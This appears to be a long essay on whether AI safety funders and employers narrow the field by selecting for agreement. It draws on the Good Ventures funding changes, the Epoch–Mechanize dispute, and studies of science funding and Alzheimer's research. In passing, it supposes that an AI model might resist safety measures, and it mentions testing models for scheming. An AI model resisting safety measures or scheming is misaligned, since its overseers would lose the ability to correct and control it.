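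### Dependence on one funder

The clearest documented case of a funder narrowing what people can work on came in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas and, by default, to stop entering new ones. The areas it left made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. The foundation said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes and wanted to concentrate on those they felt more convinced about. It accepted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

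Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told grantees in *An update from Good Ventures* that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. Among other topics, his staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds might have moral status. They could no longer fund that work through Good Ventures, even though the staff who knew the subject best had not changed their minds about it.

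In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said he felt responsible for whatever he funded, had disagreed with too many past outcomes to trust recommendations by default, and could not get to know every grantee. He also thought some topics harmed the wider movement, and hoped other donors would fund them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong and had lost funding, replied that the policy worked like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. In his view, people studied digital minds because of their beliefs about how AI would develop, so the policy excluded those beliefs along with the topic.

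Habryka also described people who had become reluctant to speak. Based on that account, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had "a chilling effect", and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This is weak evidence of how many people kept quiet, since it rests on one critic's impressions, but neither side disputed that a funder can have this effect without threatening anyone.

The consequences for technical AI safety were probably small. Several of the affected areas concerned animals, and Good Ventures planned to increase its giving overall. By October 2025, the foundation had also reversed part of the decision and was again open to proposals on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Still, a neglected agenda may not survive a year without money, even if the funder later changes its mind.

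Having two funders instead of one makes such a loss less likely. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If two independent funders each pay half of an agenda's budget, the chance of losing everything falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19 per cent. An agenda that can manage on half its budget is therefore much safer with two funders. The funders have to be independent, because donors who take advice from the same people may withdraw together.

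Good Ventures was still Open Philanthropy's main funder when *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described a major change of direction, towards working with other donors on a larger scale. This reduces the dependence on one fortune, but it does less to diversify judgement if the new donors rely on the same grantmakers.

Having more independent donors also has a drawback. One participant in the 2024 discussion noted that a single dominant funder can withhold money from projects that would embarrass or harm the whole field. The same person thought that money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had quickly gone to things that were bad and looked bad. Moskovitz had once seen FTX as a sign that he would no longer be almost alone as a donor, and its collapse made him worry about that again.

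### Why an employer might want agreement

Teams have good reasons to select for some beliefs. A member of an AI control team who thought it absurd that a model would resist safety measures could reopen the question at every meeting and keep the team from finishing a protocol. In interviews in 2024, founders of small safety organisations mostly wanted people who would help carry out an existing vision, and showed little interest in hiring a second visionary.

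Familiarity also saves time. An independent researcher told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The head of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. If the November 2026 forecasts are right, a few months' delay could do more harm than some loss of variety.

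Employers may also fear that people who do not share their mission will leave and work against it. This was the subject of a bitter dispute in 2025 involving Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects, and which had received money from Open Philanthropy. On 17 April, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who had all worked at Epoch, launched a company to enable "the full automation of the economy" (*Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, 2025). Tamay Besiroglu was one of Epoch's founders. The new company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. The three put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and wanted to realise the benefits of automation as soon as possible.

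Many people who worried about AI were furious. The head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*), and others questioned Epoch's integrity. Critics said the founders had used money meant for safety to gain the expertise for a company that would speed up AI. Some also feared that people would stop sharing information with forecasters who might later use it commercially, and concluded that forecasting organisations should choose their staff more carefully.

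An Epoch employee replied that this was a recipe for an intellectual bubble. The point is especially strong for a forecasting organisation. If Epoch had hired only people who expected AGI soon and thought it very dangerous, its forecasts would mostly have reflected the beliefs it had hired for. One of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said his staff held a range of views and that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He also noted that *AI 2027*, whose perspective he disagreed with, relied heavily on Epoch's work.

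It is also unclear whether the three broke any promise. They had expressed doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk well before they left, and one participant in the debate reported seeing no convincing evidence of a broken commitment. Another pointed out that if it is wrong to use what you learn at an organisation in ways it would dislike, then people who left OpenAI and criticised its safety record also did wrong.

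Someone suggested a third option of hiring people with varied beliefs who agree to rules of conduct, such as that forecasters should not go on to found companies that speed up AI. A critic doubted that such contracts would be legal or that anyone would sign them. If an informal norm were strong enough to stop people from founding such companies, those who think faster AI is good would not apply. A narrower rule about confidential information would be easier to defend, since people on both sides of the crux could accept it.

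The dispute shows that employers can lose staff to an opposing cause, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Suppose one in 20 sceptical hires ends up working against the mission, and the other 19 each do one unit of good. Hiring sceptics is better than leaving the posts empty unless each defector does more than 19 units of harm. If the employer could instead hire 20 believers who each do 0.8 units of good, the limit on harm falls to three units. Screening is therefore easiest to justify when a job gives access to dangerous knowledge and equally good believers are available.

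Screening for concern would not reliably prevent this sort of harm either. Ngo's history in *What just happened* is largely about people who did worry about AI. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to train larger language models partly because he thought safety research needed them, and several safety-minded researchers worked on a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Christiano has defended his work on training with human feedback and doubts that it was very important for ChatGPT. Even if he is right, people who shared the concern still helped to speed up AI.

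Even if every employer hired fairly, pay and prestige would still favour people who think building AI is fine. One commenter on the Epoch dispute observed that optimists can find lucrative opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds. A researcher in Prague described a group that decided in 2023 not to pursue ideas that might have advanced AI capabilities. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next two years.

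### At which level should views differ?

A possible compromise is for the members of each team to share premises, while different teams work from different ones. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, half expect current methods to keep working and half don't. They could form ten mixed teams, or five teams of optimists and five of pessimists. The field is equally diverse either way, but in the second arrangement nobody has to argue about first principles before starting work.

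Selecting for particular cruxes doesn't suit every kind of team. A control team can treat its premise as a working assumption, because its job is to find out what follows from it. But a forecasting group, grant panel or hiring committee often has to judge the disputed question itself. Choosing members for their conclusion decides the answer in advance, so these groups need members who disagree. By this standard, Epoch was right to employ people with different views, even though some of them later did something that its supporters hated.

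The compromise also requires employers to have different tastes. In the feedback example, all of them favoured the same side. Suppose instead that some employers double the odds for optimists and the rest double the odds for pessimists, and that each employer's applicants mirror the whole field. The results depend on how many posts each kind of employer controls:

| Posts with employers who favour optimists | Optimists' share after 10 years | Eventually |
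|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 80% |
| 70% | 62% | 100% |
| 100% | 78% | 100% |

If biased employers on each side have the same number of posts, the field stays balanced. If one side's employers have 60 per cent of the posts, that side's share of researchers slowly settles at 80 per cent. If they have two-thirds or more, the other camp eventually disappears, even though some employers are still trying hard to hire from it. A few dissenting organisations therefore can't protect a minority view in the long run unless they recruit from outside the field or select much more strongly than everyone else.

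Separate employers may still choose the same premises, so counting organisations can give a false impression of variety. Suppose each of ten employers independently has a 60 per cent chance of adopting the optimists' view. The chance that all ten choose the same side is about 0.6 per cent. If all ten follow one respected adviser, or adjust their plans to please one funder, that chance is close to 100 per cent.

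Even in a varied field, teams that read only their own side's work could go for years without learning from each other or noticing when another team is right. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their methods, so that outsiders could check a close community's claims. This would help with work that people can test now, but less with premises about much stronger systems, where the two sides may interpret the same result differently.

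No single team has much reason to maintain a variety of views in the field, because each does best by hiring people who suit its own agenda. The responsibility therefore falls on those who influence many jobs at once. A dominant funder could guarantee some money to agendas it doubts and let people who believe in them choose the projects. A training programme could recruit outside the usual networks. A company with a very large share of the field's jobs cannot rely on its competitors to maintain the variety, so it would have to let some of its own teams work from premises that its leaders reject.

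They would also need to know whether the field was drifting. A programme could survey applicants' beliefs anonymously and keep the answers from interviewers, so that nobody gains by pretending. It could then compare the totals for applicants with those for hires. If pessimists made up 40 per cent of qualified applicants but only 25 per cent of hires, they would be hired at half the rate of optimists, which is the same bias as in the feedback example.

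## What does evidence from other sciences show about selecting for agreement?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of what AI safety gains or loses when employers and funders select for agreement. The closest evidence comes from medicine and energy research, where economists have studied what happens to a field after its most prominent scientist dies, how reviewers treat proposals close to their own work, and whether a funder does worse by backing projects that experts disagree about.

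### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that matches papers by content to find 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent work. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

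After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the star's subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The total number of papers hardly changed, but the new work was unusually influential. Among people who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the most cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

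Most of the new authors were outsiders, not the star's rivals. They brought newer ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's main questions, and mostly added to its existing approaches without overturning them.

The stars had rarely kept outsiders out directly. Only three of the 452 sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. Outsiders' output grew by 13 per cent where the star had been among the more cited and by only 4 per cent elsewhere. It also grew less in close-knit subfields and where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, though several of these differences could be due to chance.

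The study supports the idea that a dominant figure can narrow a field without rejecting anybody, which Moskovitz accepted might have happened around his own grants. But it does not show that science would be better off without stars. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields, and the stars had presumably done a lot to make their subfields worth entering. The study also did not measure anyone's beliefs, so we can't tell whether the stars had surrounded themselves with people who agreed with them.

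### How reviewers judge work close to their own

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers judged proposals in their own specialty more harshly, contrary to what a funder worried about narrowness might expect. They ran their experiment inside a real grant competition, in which a US medical school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 proposals. The experimenters randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, from inside and outside the field, and hid everyone's names.

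The evaluators furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher on a ten-point scale than those closest to it. Because the assignment was random, closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, because the effect appeared in nearly all evaluators and was no stronger for the closest proposals. Using only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by 32 places in the ranking of 150.

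The experimenters also measured novelty by counting how many of a proposal's pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. The experimenters could not assign novelty at random, so those proposals may have been worse. But if novel research is a gamble, we might expect evaluators to disagree more about it. They didn't, so they may not have seen the chance of an exceptional result.

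These findings suggest another possible reason why MATS accepted so few interpretability mentors. Half of its advisers worked on interpretability, and they may have judged work they knew well most harshly. But MATS's advisers knew whom they were rating, which changes how reviewers behave.

NIH reviewers do know applicants' names. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that these reviewers were biased in favour of work close to their own and also better at judging it. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), she separated the two effects using almost 100,000 applications, though the published figures may differ slightly. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited that person's work in the previous five years.

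Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison could mistake quality for favouritism. To avoid this, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of NIH committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who serve four years and have more influence than temporary ones. She measured a proposal's quality by counting later citations of the papers that came out of it. She could do this even for rejected proposals, because NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply.

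Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. About 0.5 points of this was bias, since it did not depend on the proposal's quality. This bias helped an applicant as much as improving the proposal by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

But committees with a close permanent member were also better at telling good proposals from bad. By Li's estimates, 100 extra future citations raised an applicant's chance by about 1.1 percentage points if a permanent member was close, and by 0.7 otherwise. Strong applicants therefore benefited from both the reviewer's bias and the reviewer's knowledge, while the knowledge could hurt weak applicants more than the bias helped them.

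Li then estimated that if committees had treated close applicants like strangers, the funded research would have earned 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3 per cent for the published study. The study's abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Barring an agenda's believers from judging it would therefore remove some favouritism, but also the people most likely to spot its weak projects.

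This calculation relies on citations, which come largely from the same community as the reviewers, so if a whole field is pursuing a mistaken idea, work that shares the mistake may still be highly cited. The calculation also leaves out people who never applied. Li told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less work into their research and applications. Even a small bias could then reduce the number of good unorthodox proposals, and a study of submitted applications would miss most of that loss.

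Boudreau's and Li's results can both be right because they measured different kinds of closeness. Reviewers may be hard on proposals about topics they know but generous to people whose work they already use. *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) reports a bias similar to the one Li found at China's main science foundation, where applicants connected to a panel member were more likely to win grants.

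Discussion among reviewers can add another bias. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. The evaluators were more likely to lower their own score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise. A proposal with one admirer and one critic would therefore tend to score lower after such an exchange, even if the admirer knew more.

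### Funding what reviewers disagree about

ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, hires technical experts as programme directors for about three years each. Outside reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, but the director can overrule them in deciding which to recommend for funding, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees with the director. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

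Each extra point in a proposal's average reviewer score raised its chance of being selected by the directors by about 19 percentage points. But 55 per cent of the projects that had finished by the end of 2015 would not have won funding if ARPA-E had simply taken the highest averages. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about, such as one with scores of 5, 3 and 1 over one with three scores of 3. Having at least one enthusiastic reviewer seemed to be what mattered, since the lowest score made little difference once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the highest. The S-process builds the same preference into its rules.

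Goldstein and Kearney then looked at 165 finished projects, which had cost $393 million. The projects that directors had rescued from low scores did about as well as the rest in publications, patents and commercial progress, such as attracting private investment. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it may sound:

- With roughly 90 rescued projects and 75 others, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points in the share that published a paper, so the study could have missed a real difference of that size.
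- The directors chose the low-scoring proposals they found most promising. A funder that picked low scorers at random might do much worse.
- Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have done.
- Most of the projects had only a few years to show results, while the argument for backing disputed ideas depends on rare, large successes that may take decades.

(Kearney also works for an investment firm that supports some companies with ARPA-E funding.)

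Officials who have such freedom do not always use it. The US National Science Foundation lets its staff award some grants for unorthodox research without outside review. In 2014 it was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should on these grants, according to a *Science* magazine report cited by the Good Science Project, a group that works on improving science funding. Many staff seemed uncomfortable without reviewers to back them up. The Good Science Project's *Jeffrey Marqusee (formerly a DOD research funder)* describes a compromise from Marqusee's time funding US defence research. Marqusee and one programme manager chose risky projects themselves and gave them limited money for 12 to 18 months. Researchers with promising early results could then apply for a larger grant, which required outside review.

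A few foundations let a single reviewer get a proposal funded. Denmark's Villum Foundation, for instance, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a "golden ticket" that can secure funding for a favourite proposal whatever the others think. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have instead drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality check.

The case for a lottery is strongest if reviewers can't rank the good proposals, and the evidence on this conflicts. Li and Leila Agha's study of some 130,000 successful NIH applications, introduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, found that better scores went with more publications and citations. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers*, another group reanalysed the data and found very little difference within the top 20 per cent of scores, though reviewers could still separate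 that top group from the bottom half. If the second group is right, drawing lots within the top fifth would do little harm.

However, a lottery does not remove bias from the quality check. If reviewers pass 40 per cent of conventional proposals and only 20 per cent of equally good unusual ones, a conventional proposal is still twice as likely to win. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the research funded through lotteries, champions and ordinary panels. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about what would solve them.

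### The amyloid hypothesis

The best-known accusation that a field selected for agreement concerns Alzheimer's research. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease begins when protein fragments called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. The hypothesis guided much of the research from the early 1990s, and drug companies spent billions of dollars trying to prevent or clear the build-up.

In 2019 Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that over two dozen scientists had described how supporters of the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease held back other ideas for decades. They said these supporters had influenced who got grants, academic posts, space in leading journals and invitations to speak. By then, drug after drug had failed, and some that reduced amyloid production had even made patients' thinking slightly worse. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper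 about one form of amyloid because it contained manipulated images, which added to the impression that the field had been too trusting.

Defenders reply that funders were following the evidence, and they have a good argument from genetics. Rare mutations that alter amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein from which amyloid is made, and most develop the disease's brain changes by about 40. A rare variant that reduces amyloid protects against the disease. None of this evidence depended on the retracted paper. The early drugs may also have failed because they removed too little amyloid or were given too late, and some patients in the early trials had no amyloid build-up. Work on rival approaches also continued, and by 2023 most of the Alzheimer's drugs in trials had targets other than amyloid.

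Two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain then succeeded in large trials. The table shows how much patients with early Alzheimer's declined over about 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

| Antibody (year of results) | Patients | Decline on placebo | Decline on the drug | Difference | Patients on the drug with brain swelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab (2022) | 1,795 | 1.66 | 1.21 | 27% | 13% |
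| Donanemab (2023) | 1,736 | 2.42 | 1.72 | 29% | 24% |

Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but a few patients died. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of half a point. Another antibody, gantenerumab, failed in 2022, apparently after removing less amyloid than expected.

Removing amyloid slowed the disease in these trials, so it is hard to argue that the whole field had chased an illusion. But patients kept getting worse even after the drugs had cleared most of the amyloid, so other causes probably matter too. The trials also cannot settle the complaint about funding, because a hypothesis can be right and still have too many researchers working on it. Nobody can know what the rival hypotheses would have produced with more money. They might have led to a better drug, or they might have failed as semaglutide did. Some researchers hoped this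 diabetes drug would help partly by reducing inflammation, but it did not slow Alzheimer's in two large trials that reported in November 2025.

### What carries over to AI safety

None of these studies tested selection by belief. A proposal can combine keywords in a new way and still accept all of a field's main assumptions, and two scientists who cite each other may disagree about everything important. The findings about how people behave probably apply to AI safety better than the findings about which projects succeed, because the latter require a measure of success that AI safety lacks.

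Outsiders seem likely to stay away from dominant figures in AI safety too, because the field has a few very prominent people and close networks, the conditions under which Azoulay and colleagues found less entry. The barrier may be even higher in AI safety. The outsiders in their study already had posts and laboratories in other parts of a huge profession, with over 200,000 faculty members in US medical schools and academic medical centres alone. Someone who wants to work full-time on AI safety often needs a job, a grant or computing power from one of a few organisations, and so needs the approval of insiders. But the field is young, and machine learning academics can enter it without giving up their posts.

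Favouritism towards familiar people probably carries over too, since reviewers in a small field will know many of the applicants. It is less clear whether reviewers' expertise would make up for this favouritism, as it slightly did at the NIH. An interpretability researcher can probably tell better than an outsider whether an interpretability experiment will work, but is not necessarily a better judge of whether interpretability will matter for much stronger systems. Citations by other interpretability researchers would not settle that question either. A funder could use specialists to compare projects within an agenda and a mixed group to decide how much the agenda should get.

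ARPA-E's record gives some support to letting one enthusiast overrule a panel, but its directors leave after a few years and their successors bring different tastes. If the same person chose projects for a decade, the field could end up with that person's cruxes. ARPA-E can also judge its directors' choices by testing whether the technology works, as with a battery. An AI safety funder could copy the short terms, but would find it harder to tell which directors had chosen well.

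The amyloid case resembles AI safety in that researchers had to commit to a theory long before a decisive test was possible. It took about 30 years to get from the hypothesis to a clearly successful trial, even though everyone agreed on the goal of slowing patients' decline. In AI safety, the first decisive test of a method for controlling a much stronger system might come only when the method is put to use, and a failure then could be catastrophic. Waiting for results before supporting rival theories is therefore riskier than it was in the amyloid case.

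A training programme could get better evidence from its own admissions than from studies in medicine. It could reserve some places for applicants near the cut-off and decide at random whether to fill each one by average score or by one adviser's choice. With 40 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 percentage points in the share still doing safety research a year later, so the programme would need several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect. It would also need judges from rival camps to assess the work without knowing how each person was selected.
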